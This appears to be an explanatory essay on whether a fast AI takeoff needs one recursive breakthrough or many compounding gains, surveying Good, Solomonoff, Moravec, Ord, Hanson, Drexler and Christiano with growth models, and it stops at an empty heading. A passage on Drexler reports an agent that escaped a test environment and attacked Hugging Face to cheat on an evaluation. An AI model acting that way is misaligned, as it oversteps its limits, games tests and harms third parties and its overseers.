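# Does a fast AI takeoff need a single recursive breakthrough, or can gains across many fields compound into one?

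## What is a fast takeoff, and what are the two accounts of how it could happen?

An AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence (AI) goes from being roughly as useful as a human to transforming technology and the economy. A takeoff is fast if it takes months or a few years. Its speed matters mostly because it determines how much time governments, companies and researchers would have to notice the change and respond.

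Writers draw the line between slow and fast takeoff in different places. The research group AI Impacts sets out two well-known definitions. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes to days, moderate if it lasts months or years, and slow if it lasts decades or centuries. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed an economic test, under which takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. At its current growth rate of about 3 per cent a year, world output takes more than twenty years to double, so even a takeoff that is slow by Christiano's test could bring faster growth than the world economy has ever had.

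*Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes another way to measure takeoff speed. The researcher Tom Davidson measures the time between AI that could do 20 per cent of jobs and AI that could do all of them. The essay also notes an oddity in the older terms "slow" and "fast" takeoff. If both end at the same point, AI is more capable at every earlier date on the slow path, because the gradual climb starts sooner.

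Bostrom's scale measures machine intelligence and Christiano's measures output, which need not accelerate together. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, separate "narrow" capabilities, which help to find better AI algorithms, from "broad" ones, which raise economic output. Algorithms could improve faster and faster while output kept growing at its old pace, for instance if AI overtook people at optimising code but lacked the data to overtake them in other practical work. They acknowledge that this division is a simplification, since skill at optimising algorithms would probably come with skill at mathematics and at programming generally. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, say a gap could also arise because experiments, new supply chains and regulatory approval take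 time, so even AI systems better than people at everything might not speed up technology much.

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, applies the term even when people still do almost all the work or the gains soon fizzle out. An intelligence explosion is a much stronger event, an AI-driven acceleration of AI progress that compresses years of advances into months or less. Chan and colleagues use the term this way, but Cunningham and colleagues reserve it for a mathematical limit in which capabilities go to infinity in finite time.

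### The two accounts

The older account places the cause inside AI research. I. J. Good, a British mathematician, argued in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would set off an intelligence explosion, and recent versions concentrate on software. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* gives the simplest version, which supposes that AI can do all of AI research. Better algorithms then let a company run more AI researchers on the chips it already has, and those researchers find still better algorithms, which let the company run even more researchers. This software loop needs no new factories, and a company can put an improved system to work on research almost at once, whereas better hardware, as Chan and colleagues note, typically takes years of manufacturing and construction. In this account, the wider economy changes after very capable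 systems already exist.

In the rival account, AI brings moderate gains in many fields, including programming, engineering, chip design and logistics. None of these gains is large enough to sustain an acceleration alone, but they can form a cross-field loop, in which progress in one field speeds research in another, which in time speeds the first. For example, better design software might shorten the work on a new chip, cheaper chips would allow larger AI models, and the models would help programmers improve the design software. There is also an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more chips, machines and research, which raise output again. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) presents a growth model of these loops, in which growth becomes explosive if together they outweigh the rising difficulty of research. In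 this account, no single laboratory or invention has to set off the takeoff, and the economy accelerates along with AI.

The two accounts differ on which feedback loop would contribute most to a fast takeoff. Both could be right, because a loop within AI research could operate inside a wider one across many fields. But neither loop may be enough if research gets harder too quickly or is held up too long by a slow step.

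### A closed loop and a sudden start

The phrase "a single recursive breakthrough" combines two claims, either of which can be true without the other. The first is that feedback within AI research can accelerate AI progress without help from gains in other fields. The second is that this process starts with an insight or system that quickly takes AI from far below the level of human researchers to their level or above.

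AI could take over AI research gradually. Forethought's research note *How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?* (2025) treats how long this handover takes and whether progress then keeps accelerating as separate questions. It defines the handover as starting when 1 per cent more AI researchers would add over a tenth as much to the pace of progress as 1 per cent more human researchers, and ending when they would add over nine-tenths as much. The handover could take anywhere from months to decades, during which the pace of progress might double or rise a hundredfold. The note gives two reasons to doubt that it would be extremely sudden: research consists of varied tasks that AI will learn at different times, and training a leading model takes about three months. A handover spread over several years could still end with AI research that depends only on AI, without a breakthrough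 that could be dated to a particular day.

AI capability can also jump suddenly without a self-improvement loop. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* collects arguments for a jump, some of which do not depend on self-improvement. One appeals to human evolution, in which intelligence seems to have abruptly increased what our ancestors could do. AI Impacts answers that evolution does not appear to have been selecting for the things humans excel at, so it is a poor guide to AI development, where engineers aim at those abilities directly. Another argument is that extra hardware might bring outsized gains. AI Impacts replies that developers would probably have used such a cheap improvement earlier. Even if one of these jumps did happen, progress might then continue from the higher level at its former pace.

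The many-field account also leaves open whether a takeoff would start suddenly. Forethought suggests that a large and rapid gain from the software loop could automate chip technology and chip production very suddenly. A jump within AI research would then set off feedback across several industries. A smooth record of AI progress is therefore evidence against a sudden start, but not against the single-field loop.

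### Growth that outruns an exponential

Linear growth adds the same amount every year. Exponential growth adds the same percentage every year, so each doubling takes as long as the last. In explosive growth, the percentage rate keeps rising, and the quantity outpaces any exponential. The table shows a quantity that starts at 1 and takes two years to double for the first time.

| Rise | Linear | Exponential | Explosive |
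|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 2 years | 2 years | 2 years |
| 2 to 4 | 4 years | 2 years | 1 year |
| 4 to 8 | 8 years | 2 years | 6 months |
| 8 to 16 | 16 years | 2 years | 3 months |
| Whole rise, 1 to 16 | 30 years | 8 years | 3 years 9 months |

The explosive column follows a toy model that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985 and that Ord retells. In the model, computing speed first doubles in two years. The researchers responsible are programs running on these computers, so they then work twice as fast and need only one year for the next doubling, six months for the one after, and so on. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into four years. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen literally. Computing speed can't become infinite, so the model must stop being accurate before the four years are over.

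Growth of this kind has happened in the real world. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, give the example of world population, which took about 1,100 years to grow from 200 million to 400 million. The next four doublings took 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. They add that in practice acceleration is always part of an S-shaped curve, because returns fall as a system nears a physical limit.

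Ord points to another limit on acceleration, the generation time, which is the time one trip around a feedback loop takes. Designing a better training process might take months, while designing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips might take decades. Generation time differs from doubling time. A loop that doubles its input in one second has the same doubling time as a loop that quadruples its input in two, but the second has twice the generation time. Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can shrink towards zero. If they reach a floor, and each trip still brings the same percentage gain, the growth rate climbs for a while and then settles at a constant, possibly very high, level, so progress becomes exponential again after accelerating a great deal.

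### Diminishing returns and the return to research

In most fields each further advance costs more research effort than the last. Economists call this diminishing returns to research. A short equation expresses it, for a fixed amount of effort:

dS/dt = S^(1−β)

Here S is the level of a technology, such as the efficiency of AI software, and dS/dt is the speed at which it improves. The number β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by S gives the proportional growth rate, S^(−β), so the sign of β decides the outcome:

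- If β is above zero, the growth rate falls as the technology advances. Progress continues, but each doubling takes longer than the one before.
- If β is exactly zero, the growth rate stays the same and growth is exponential.
- If β is below zero, each advance makes the next so much easier that the growth rate rises, and growth is explosive.

More exactly, each doubling takes 2^β times as long as the previous one. The table's three columns show β = 1, β = 0 and β = −1.

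Bostrom expressed the same relationship between effort and difficulty as a formula, which the online commentary *Superintelligence 6* reproduces. The rate of change in intelligence equals "optimization power", the effort that goes into improving the system, divided by "recalcitrance", the system's resistance to improvement. Evidence from ordinary industries puts β above zero. Cunningham and colleagues cite research on fields from agriculture to semiconductors in which steady progress has required ever more research.

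Those industries kept improving because research effort grew. The return to research, r, is the long-run percentage growth in a technology for each one per cent growth in research effort. In the note with the population figures, Davidson and colleagues estimate that r for recent chip research is about 5, counting all the inputs to that research. At that value, if research effort on chips grows by 7.4 per cent a year, chip technology improves by 5 × 7.4 = 37 per cent a year. Each time the total effort ever spent on chips doubles, the technology doubles five times, a 32-fold gain.

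The link between r and β appears once research effort, R, enters the equation. The economist Charles Jones introduced the standard form in 1995:

dS/dt = R^λ × S^(1−β)

The exponent λ is at most 1, because people who work on a problem at the same time partly duplicate one another's work. The growth rate is now R^λ × S^(−β). For that rate to stay constant, λ times the growth rate of R must equal β times the growth rate of S, which gives r = λ/β. Without duplication, λ is 1, so an r of 5 corresponds to a β of 0.2.

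A value of r above 1 makes progress accelerate only in a closed loop, where a technology supplies its own researchers. In the software loop, once AI does all the research, software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so R rises in proportion to S. Progress then slows if r is below 1, continues at the same rate if r equals 1, and accelerates for as long as r stays above 1. Chips improved at a roughly steady exponential rate for decades, even with an r well above 1, because better chips did not bring a proportionate increase in the number of people designing them.

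AI will do part of a field's research before it does all of it. Growth models represent this with the automation share, f, the fraction of the field's tasks that AI does in place of people. An f of 0.05 means AI does one task in twenty. The share can lag behind what AI is able to do because, as Cunningham and colleagues observe, slow adoption or regulation may keep people in jobs that AI could take over. The remaining tasks may also be a bottleneck, a slow input that limits overall progress because faster inputs cannot replace it. If a project spends half its time programming and half waiting for experiments, AI that made programming instantaneous would double the project's pace, but further improvements in programming would not speed it up any more.

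## What did I. J. Good argue, and does an explosion follow?

In 1951 Alan Turing thought it probable that machine thinking, once it had started, would soon outstrip human powers, in a passage that Muehlhauser (2012) quotes in *AI Risk & Opportunity*. Good, who had worked with Turing on early computer designs, added a mechanism by which this could happen. He sketched it in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), a report based on an IBM lecture, and gave it its best-known form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which some later writers date to 1966.

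The 1965 paper defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The argument takes up only a few lines. With its unstated steps written out, it runs as follows:

1. People can build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine is far better at it than any person.
3. It can therefore design a machine better than itself.
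4. The new machine can do the same, and so can each of its successors.
5. The gains do not shrink, and the work does not slow down, quickly enough to halt the series early.
6. Machine intelligence therefore explodes and leaves human intelligence far behind.

The point about design is true by definition. The claim that the machine can improve on itself also has some support. People designed the machine, so a far better designer should find improvements they missed, as long as a better machine is possible. Good only implies that the process repeats, as Ord points out, and he omits the condition about shrinking gains. He still wrote that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

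Good did answer objections to other parts of the argument. B. V. Bowden said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it was easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary intelligence would be a waste of money, but thought it fairly probable that twice the money would buy ultraintelligence. In one science fiction story, a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. Good replied that it could still improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment. In the paper's most famous line, he wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

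### How Good expected the first machine to arrive

Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain a very large artificial neural network, with an ordinary computer attached for more formal work. It would be taught much like a child, by rewarding and punishing its responses. Because the brain does so much at once, Good thought the machine would probably need millions of units working in parallel, perhaps linked by tiny radio transmitters. At ten dollars per artificial neuron, simulating a whole brain might cost a hundred billion dollars. Good doubted that anyone would put up even about £100 million, a "millikeynes", which is a thousandth of one economist's estimate of what John Maynard Keynes had been worth to the world. In the 1959 report, a much cheaper machine, costing $100 million, starts the explosion.

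The 1959 report also contains Good's clearest statement of how sudden the change would be. He thought that no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was close to a "critical size", so there would be only a very short time between having no very good machine and having a great many excellent ones. He therefore considered work on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers especially important, because it would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt.

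In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) gave a further reason to expect a jump. Evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby, but only about a million of those years involved human forms, so Good expected the hard part to be building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the potential of a human baby would cost many times more than the lizard machine, but a "baby Newton" would cost only a small percentage more than the baby machine. People could then educate this machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Good used "explosive" to mean development far faster than in any science before, with giant strides every month in fields such as medicine.

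Good's dates were too early. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take between about 13 and 30 years, in 1962 he guessed 1978, and in 1965 he thought an ultraintelligent machine more likely than not before the end of the century. Later evidence also counts against his idea of a critical size. Ord lists several ways AI has already contributed to AI research, including a more efficient method of matrix multiplication in 2022 and, more recently, code for new AI systems. The systems that made these contributions were all useful well before any machine surpassed people at everything, which is evidence for a longer transition than Good feared.

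Good's argument needs a machine above a certain level of ability, but people could reach that level through either a single decisive insight or decades of small improvements. In his 1965 paper, Good expected them to get there by "successive approximation", using speculation, theory and experiment, after many people have "talked big, and others have built small". Until then, he thought, the best intellectual work would probably come from people and machines working closely together. The language of a breakthrough came later. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993, reprinted in 2013 as *Technological Singularity*), the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge credited Good with capturing "the essence of the runaway" and called the creation of greater-than-human intelligence a "breakthrough". Vinge used the word for the result, which he thought science might achieve by several means.

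### From an argument to equations

Good gave no formula for the explosion. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, supplied one for a world in which machines have become as capable as human computer scientists. The model has two equations:

dc/dt = m × x

dx/dt = 0.173 × c × x

Here c is the size of the computer science community, counting both people and machines, x is the computing power a dollar buys, and m is the rate of spending on AI researchers. Both c and x start at 1. If c stayed at 1, computing power per dollar would double every four years, roughly as it did in Solomonoff's day. In the model, however, as computing gets cheaper, the same spending adds more researchers, and they make computing cheaper still.

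Both quantities reach infinity in finite time, and the budget determines when. If a year's spending at the starting price would buy as much research capacity as the whole human community has, they get there in about four and a half years. With a tenth of that spending it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth about 21 and a half. Ord's simplified four-year version leaves out spending.

Solomonoff noted that infinities in science usually mean that the equations have broken down. But he thought it very likely that the research community would grow a hundredfold over the 11 years, enough to fit a century of inventions into one year. In his model, a community of a given size always improves computing by the same percentage, so research has no diminishing returns. He recognised that past improvement had depended on radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits, and that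 confidence in those still undiscovered was a matter of faith. The model also needed a steady budget and ever cheaper hardware, so it was not a closed software loop.

The roboticist Hans Moravec modeled the same feedback in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999). He assumed that each fixed addition to the world's knowledge multiplies computer speed by the same factor. If people add knowledge at a steady rate, speed grows exponentially. If computers instead add all the knowledge, at a rate proportional to their speed, their speed becomes infinite in the time people would have needed to raise it about 2.7-fold.

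Moravec later found, as Ord recounts, that machine speed can reach infinity in finite time without rising exponentially from one generation to the next. Suppose the time needed to design each generation is inversely proportional to the speed of the machines designing it. If speeds rise quadratically, as 1, 4, 9, 16, the design times are 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, which add up to only about 1.64. A linear rise is too slow, because speeds of 1, 2, 3, 4 give design times of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, whose total grows without limit.

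Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, reduced the model to a single equation:

dx/dt = x^((n+1)/n)

If x starts at 1, it reaches infinity at time n. This happens at time 1 with an exponent of 2, at time 10 with an exponent of 1.1, and at time 100 with an exponent of 1.01. Moravec's n corresponds to a β of −1/n in the research equation with fixed effort, so even a β just below zero leads to infinity in finite time.

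Hal Finney soon objected to Moravec's equations, in a message that Hanson (1999) quotes in *Re: Hans Moravec*. He thought knowledge was unlikely to keep growing in proportion to total computing power, because returns would diminish and coordinating ever more computers and people would waste some of their effort.

Ord traces the term "recursive self-improvement" to 2001 work by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher. In 2008 Yudkowsky defended a fast, local takeoff in a debate with the economist Robin Hanson, who expected growth to come from many smaller gains spread across the economy. By 2013 Yudkowsky was describing the central question as one of "returns on cognitive reinvestment". A system can use its intelligence to get more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms, each of which gives it more intelligence to use in the next round. Whether the process takes off depends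 on how much intelligence each round adds, a condition missing from Good's argument.

### Improvement without an explosion

The condition matters because each machine could design a better one without causing an explosion. Suppose the first machine designs one that is 50 per cent more capable, that machine designs one 25 per cent better than itself, and each later gain is half the one before. Every machine designs a better one, as Good said it would, and the process never ends, but no machine becomes even 2.4 times as capable as the first.

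A blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) gives a less extreme case. Exponential improvements in the inputs to chess programs have brought only linear improvement in their ratings. If designing machines is like chess, intelligence would grow at a rate proportional to its own logarithm, which is barely faster than linear growth.

The philosopher David Thorstad makes the fullest case against Good's conclusion in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. Thorstad grants that general intelligence is a meaningful idea and that machines may approach the human level, but disputes that machine intelligence will then accelerate until it is orders of magnitude beyond ours. To show how strong this claim is, Thorstad cites a model of Bostrom's in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and reaches infinity at 18. Thorstad thinks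 such a claim is implausible at the outset and so needs very strong evidence. That is reasonable, but a fast takeoff requires much less. Ord notes that if AI made research ten times faster, with no further acceleration, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress.

Thorstad's main evidence is that research has diminishing returns. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, after adjusting for inflation, but less than one per billion in the 2000s. Research productivity in computer chips fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, because keeping up the pace of progress took much more research. Thorstad argues that AIs doing research would also face diminishing returns, because the easy discoveries run out no matter who is looking for them.

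This is a strong objection to Good's "unquestionably", but it does not settle whether an explosion will happen. The drug and chip figures show that ideas get harder to find, but not that the difficulty would grow faster than an AI workforce that expands with each advance. New drugs can't do pharmaceutical research, but AI software can help improve itself, so its progress can still accelerate if the return to research, r, is above 1. Whether r is that high for AI software has to be measured.

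Thorstad also appeals to bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of an algorithm's steps become faster and the rest do not, the algorithm can become at most ten times faster. A similar limit on research would still leave room for a tenfold gain. Thorstad's physical bottlenecks, such as mining materials and building factories, matter less to a feedback loop that runs only through software.

Physical limits must eventually stop any acceleration, as Thorstad argues, citing the difficulty of building transistors only about ten atoms across. It is unclear how much progress would come first. Ord distinguishes limits on intelligence itself from lower ceilings on silicon chips, neural networks or training data. An explosion could stall at any of these limits, and they may not all be far above the human level. Good admitted in 1962 that machines might never match gifted people, but he bet against such a ceiling.

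Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it. Exponential increases in computing power have brought roughly linear gains in chess and Go ratings, protein folding and weather prediction. The number of transistors on leading chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

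Part of this evidence depends on the choice of scale. Ord points out that the Elo ratings used in chess and Go are logarithmic. Every 400 points multiply a player's odds against a given opponent by ten, so a steady rise in rating is also an exponential rise in the odds of winning. This reply does not cover protein folding or the weather. A better answer is that the software loop does not depend on any scale of intelligence. Greater efficiency provides more AI researchers, whether or not each counts as more intelligent. Ord calls the result a "labour explosion" and regards it as something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on making its successors cleverer.

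Thorstad's criticism of the philosopher David Chalmers is harder to answer. Chalmers argued that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. As an example, he compared Turing, who helped invent the computer, with an average person, who would have designed nothing important. Thorstad objects that one example from the beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were plentiful, cannot show that returns would stay high through many rounds of self-improvement. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than him but much worse at designing computers. Similarly, Bostrom's suggestions for rapid improvement, such as simplifying a simulated brain or training on a whole library, could plausibly bring some quick gains, but they give no reason to expect the gains to continue.

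Ord reaches a similar conclusion mathematically. Returns measured over a limited range cannot confirm or rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about what happens outside that range, because later returns can make up for weak early ones or cancel out strong ones. High measured returns are still evidence for an explosion, and low ones are evidence against it.

### Why the time per loop matters

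In Solomonoff's and Moravec's equations, improvement is continuous, so each tiny gain immediately speeds up the next. Real AI systems improve in steps, because a company has to design, train and deploy a new system before it can help build its successor. Ord's main result concerns what changes when a model includes these steps.

Ord writes A_n for a system's capability after n trips around the feedback loop and T_n for the generation time of the nth trip. Capability reaches infinity at a finite date, which would appear on a graph as a vertical asymptote, if and only if two conditions hold:

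- **The Zeno condition:** the generation times T_1 + T_2 + T_3 + … add up to a finite total.
- **The boundlessness condition:** capability eventually passes every finite level as the trips continue.

In the proof, each trip adds a finite amount of capability, so reaching infinity takes infinitely many trips. These can all finish before a given date only if their times add up to a finite total. Capability must also have no ceiling, because otherwise even infinitely many trips would leave it finite. When both conditions hold, all the trips finish by a definite date, and capability passes every level before then.

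If every trip takes the same time, the total time has no limit, so capability can't have a vertical asymptote. It can still grow faster than any exponential, as in the middle column of the table, where each trip takes six months and adds the square of the current capability. In the right-hand column, each trip adds only 1 but takes half as long as the one before, so the total time is finite and there is an asymptote.

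| Trips completed | Six months per trip, gain equal to capability squared | First trip six months, each later trip half as long, gain of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 at the start | 1 at the start |
| 1 | 2 at 6 months | 2 at 6 months |
| 2 | 6 at 12 months | 3 at 9 months |
| 3 | 42 at 18 months | 4 at 10.5 months |
| 4 | 1,806 at 24 months | 5 at 11.25 months |
| 5 | 3,263,442 at 30 months | 6 at 11.6 months |

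The system with fixed six-month trips passes three million in two and a half years, and its percentage gain rises with every trip, but its capability is finite at every date. A continuous model with the same squaring rule would reach infinity after only six months. The capability of the system with shrinking trips grows without limit as the date approaches 12 months, even though its percentage gains fall from 100 per cent on the first trip to 20 per cent on the fifth. Capability can therefore grow without limit in a finite time despite diminishing percentage gains, if the trips shorten fast enough.

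For progress to reach an asymptote, generation times must approach zero quickly enough. If they fall as six months, three months, two months, one and a half months and so on, ten generations take about a year and a half and a million take about seven years, but the total time has no upper limit. There is then no asymptote, however large the gain from each generation. Ord shows that a slightly faster decline would be enough, with the time for the nth generation proportional to 1/n^1.01 instead of 1/n.

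Ord expects any growth faster than exponential to stop short of an asymptote, because real generation times probably have a floor. This rules out little that matters for a fast takeoff. After 20 trips, the system with shrinking trips has a capability of only 21, even though it is about half a minute from reaching infinity. For nearly the whole year, it is much less capable than the other system becomes in its third year. Good's explosion, in which machines leave human intelligence far behind and science moves faster than ever before, does not require an asymptote.

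Generation time also affects whether a single discovery could start a takeoff. An AI agent can rewrite its scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools and organises its work, in seconds. Ord expects such short loops to run out of improvements quickly if nothing else changes, because they improve only a tiny part of what makes AI better at research. Larger gains would probably require slower loops, such as training better models.

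## Who proposed that many smaller gains could do the same work?

Several writers proposed the many-field account. They agreed that AI's effects would be widespread but disagreed about how quickly those effects would build up. Robin Hanson set out an early version in his 2008 blog debate with Yudkowsky, later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013).

### Hanson's storms of improvement

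Hanson began with the tools that people use to make other tools. These can form a small version of a cross-field loop, in which tool A helps people improve B, B helps them improve C, C helps them improve D, and D helps them improve A. If the loop is short and each tool helps the next a great deal, the whole set may improve very fast. But Hanson thought that such "storms" of mutual improvement usually ended quickly, and that no more than three in human history had been large and lasting enough to substantially change the growth rate of the world economy.

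He then imagined a company, UberTool, that improves its own tools, uses the better tools to improve them further, and keeps the main results to itself until its costs are so low that it can take over most industries. The nearest real case Hanson knew was the team of Douglas Engelbart, an American computer pioneer. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools, and in 1968 he showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Yet he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Its tools had not made the team radically more productive, even at improving tools. Hanson concluded that most tools need "thousands of small insights", which usually build up across a large community of makers and users.

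Hanson also listed conditions that determine how far the best competitor gets ahead of the rest. The lead is smaller if information leaks and if competitors share technical standards, which let them use what leaks. It is also smaller if competitors buy inputs from one another, because a winner's suppliers then gain too. He thought leaks were the main reason success had been more evenly shared in farming and industry than in some earlier innovations.

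Yudkowsky accepted the list and added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. He thought that recursivity, together with the advantage that past wins give in later rounds, explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team did not. Better software left Engelbart's engineers with the same brains, whereas an AI that designs AI improves the designer. Hanson did not see why AIs would have more of this advantage than human teams with good tools, and he argued that an AI able to rewrite itself might still lack the wisdom to do it usefully. The disagreement partly depends on the return to research in AI, for which neither had a measurement.

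Hanson expected rapid economic growth. He extrapolated from past changes in growth to a doubling time for the economy that Yudkowsky gave as one month. Yudkowsky objected that no single figure could fit every possible innovation. He thought a series of drugs that each added five IQ points might bring a doubling time of about seven years, while a superintelligence would not have to wait a month. Hanson answered that his was an overall estimate, made without knowing which innovation would come next.

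Hanson therefore based the speed in his forecast on economic history. His points about small insights, trade and copying are reasons to expect many firms to share in a takeoff, but not to expect it to be fast. His remark that storms usually die out counts against a cross-field loop as much as against a lone laboratory.

Both men have turned out to be partly wrong. Hanson expected software copies of human brains to play the main role, but machine learning advanced faster, as the blog essay *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts. Yudkowsky has conceded that deep learning, the training of large neural networks, scaled and generalised much earlier than the view he defended in 2008 implied. Several companies now offer general-purpose models of similar ability, as one would expect from Hanson's point about leaks. But each model handles work from translation to programming,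 so its developer did not have to build a separate tool for each skill. In Hanson's favour, the models learned those skills from text that millions of people had written.

### Drexler's services

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, kept Good's feedback loop but argued that it doesn't need a single machine. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) treats AI research as a collection of loosely connected tasks, such as developing training algorithms, writing benchmarks, searching for better network designs and designing chips. Developers can automate these tasks in any order, and none requires a system that can do everything or rewrite itself. As developers automate more of them, the feedback loop speeds up, until AI does nearly all the work. Drexler called the end point "comprehensive AI services", a pool of systems that perform tasks for clients, including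 creating new services.

Translation shows how the division of labour would work. A superb translation system might need deep knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology, but it does not need to be able to do AI research. A separate development service can do that research better, because it can pool data from every copy in use, use far more computing power than a single translation needs, and test the new version before release. Developers of self-driving cars could likewise learn from the millions of miles a whole fleet covers in a day, whereas a car that modified itself could learn only from its own driving.

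Drexler's account is distributed in a narrower sense than Hanson's. Many systems share the work, but most of the loop still runs inside AI research, with chip design as the main link to another industry. He thought the loop could run at a pace with "no obvious limits". If he is right, a fast takeoff does not need a breakthrough that produces one self-improving machine, but it does need advances in AI research to speed up further advances.

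The AI researcher Richard Ngo, who discussed the model with Drexler several times, called the ideas important in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) but was sceptical of many of the conclusions. A common objection is that integrated agents would outcompete collections of services. With separate services, someone has to break a large project into bounded tasks, check that the results fit together and revise the plan when they don't. A capable agent could do this itself and carry what it learned from one task into the next. An owner who wants to make money and doesn't much mind how might pay a great deal for such an agent. Drexler answered that putting research ability inside an agent makes it harder to build and no better at the work, since services could supply whatever the agent could.

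Drexler thought that services such as translation, theorem proving and computer hacking would, or readily could, come from substantially distinct systems. The market has mostly moved in the other direction. One general-purpose model can now do all of these, and companies sell such models as agents that carry out long tasks. These agents sometimes go beyond their task. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* that in July 2026 an agent running on two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in an attempt to cheat on an evaluation. Drexler was closer to right about how AI improves. Developers train each new model centrally on pooled data, and the resulting agents do not retrain themselves as they work.

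### Christiano's slightly worse AI

Christiano's 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds* took up some of Hanson's arguments and added new ones. Its subject is the period just before extremely capable AI arrives, and its main argument has three steps:

1. Before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, someone will probably build one that is slightly worse.
2. The slightly worse AI will be almost as useful, so it will already have made the economy grow much faster.
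3. The same holds for the AI before that one, so growth will climb over a period of years instead of staying at its old rate until a decisive system appears.

The second step relies on competition. Many developers are trying to make AI as useful as they can, so a large, easy improvement should not go unused for long.

By Christiano's test, a takeoff counts as slow if world output doubles over four years (an average of about 19 per cent a year) before it first doubles in one year (100 per cent). He also expected output to double over eight years (about 9 per cent a year) before it doubled over two (about 41 per cent a year). The table shows two made-up paths for an economy that starts with an output of 100.

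| Year | Growth on path A | Output on path A | Growth on path B | Output on path B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 103 | 3% | 103 |
| 2 | 3% | 106 | 3% | 106 |
| 3 | 20% | 127 | 3% | 109 |
| 4 | 58% | 201 | 3% | 113 |
| 5 | 100% | 402 | 100% | 225 |

Path A counts as slow because output has doubled by the end of the fourth year, before the first one-year doubling begins. Path B counts as fast. But growth on path A, too, rises from 3 per cent to 100 per cent in only three years. Christiano thought a "slow" takeoff would play out over a few years, which is still fast by the usual standard. He and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about how much warning there would be in the economy.

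Yudkowsky attacked the second step, the weakest in the argument, in a 2021 exchange with Christiano. A slightly worse version of a technology can be much less useful. An hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, it was nearly critical but produced hardly any power. The Wright brothers' earlier prototypes were not just slower versions of their first aeroplane. Rules and habits can create thresholds too. By 2021 scientists could design a vaccine in a day, and most of the remaining delay was bureaucratic, so an AI that did the design in an hour would have made little difference. Yudkowsky therefore thought that world output could keep growing at about 5 per cent a year until an AI was capable enough to get round such obstacles, and that by then it would be too late for a four-year doubling.

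They also disagreed about whether the gap between chimpanzees and humans is a guide to AI. Christiano gave much the same answer as AI Impacts, that evolution, unlike AI developers, was not selecting for usefulness. Yudkowsky thought this missed the point, because the human case is still proof that a modest change can open up many abilities at once, and AI developers could come across such a change before weaker systems had time to spread through the economy.

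The objection about thresholds weakens Christiano's test more than it weakens his claim that AI improves gradually, because AI could get steadily better for years while output hardly responded. Even if his argument is sound, it does not remove the need for a closed loop. An AI slightly worse than the best possible researcher could presumably run the software loop too, a little more slowly. Christiano argues that the acceleration would be visible across the economy early on, whichever loop was driving it. He was not certain of this, and according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* he put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

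The evidence so far is mixed. AI became useful to hundreds of millions of people long before any system could do everything, as Christiano would have predicted. But models have become far more capable without noticeably accelerating world output, which is closer to what Yudkowsky expected. The test is still open, but if output doubles in a single year before the end of the decade, Christiano will probably lose, unless growth first rises steeply for a year or two, as on path A.

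### Broad automation instead of research

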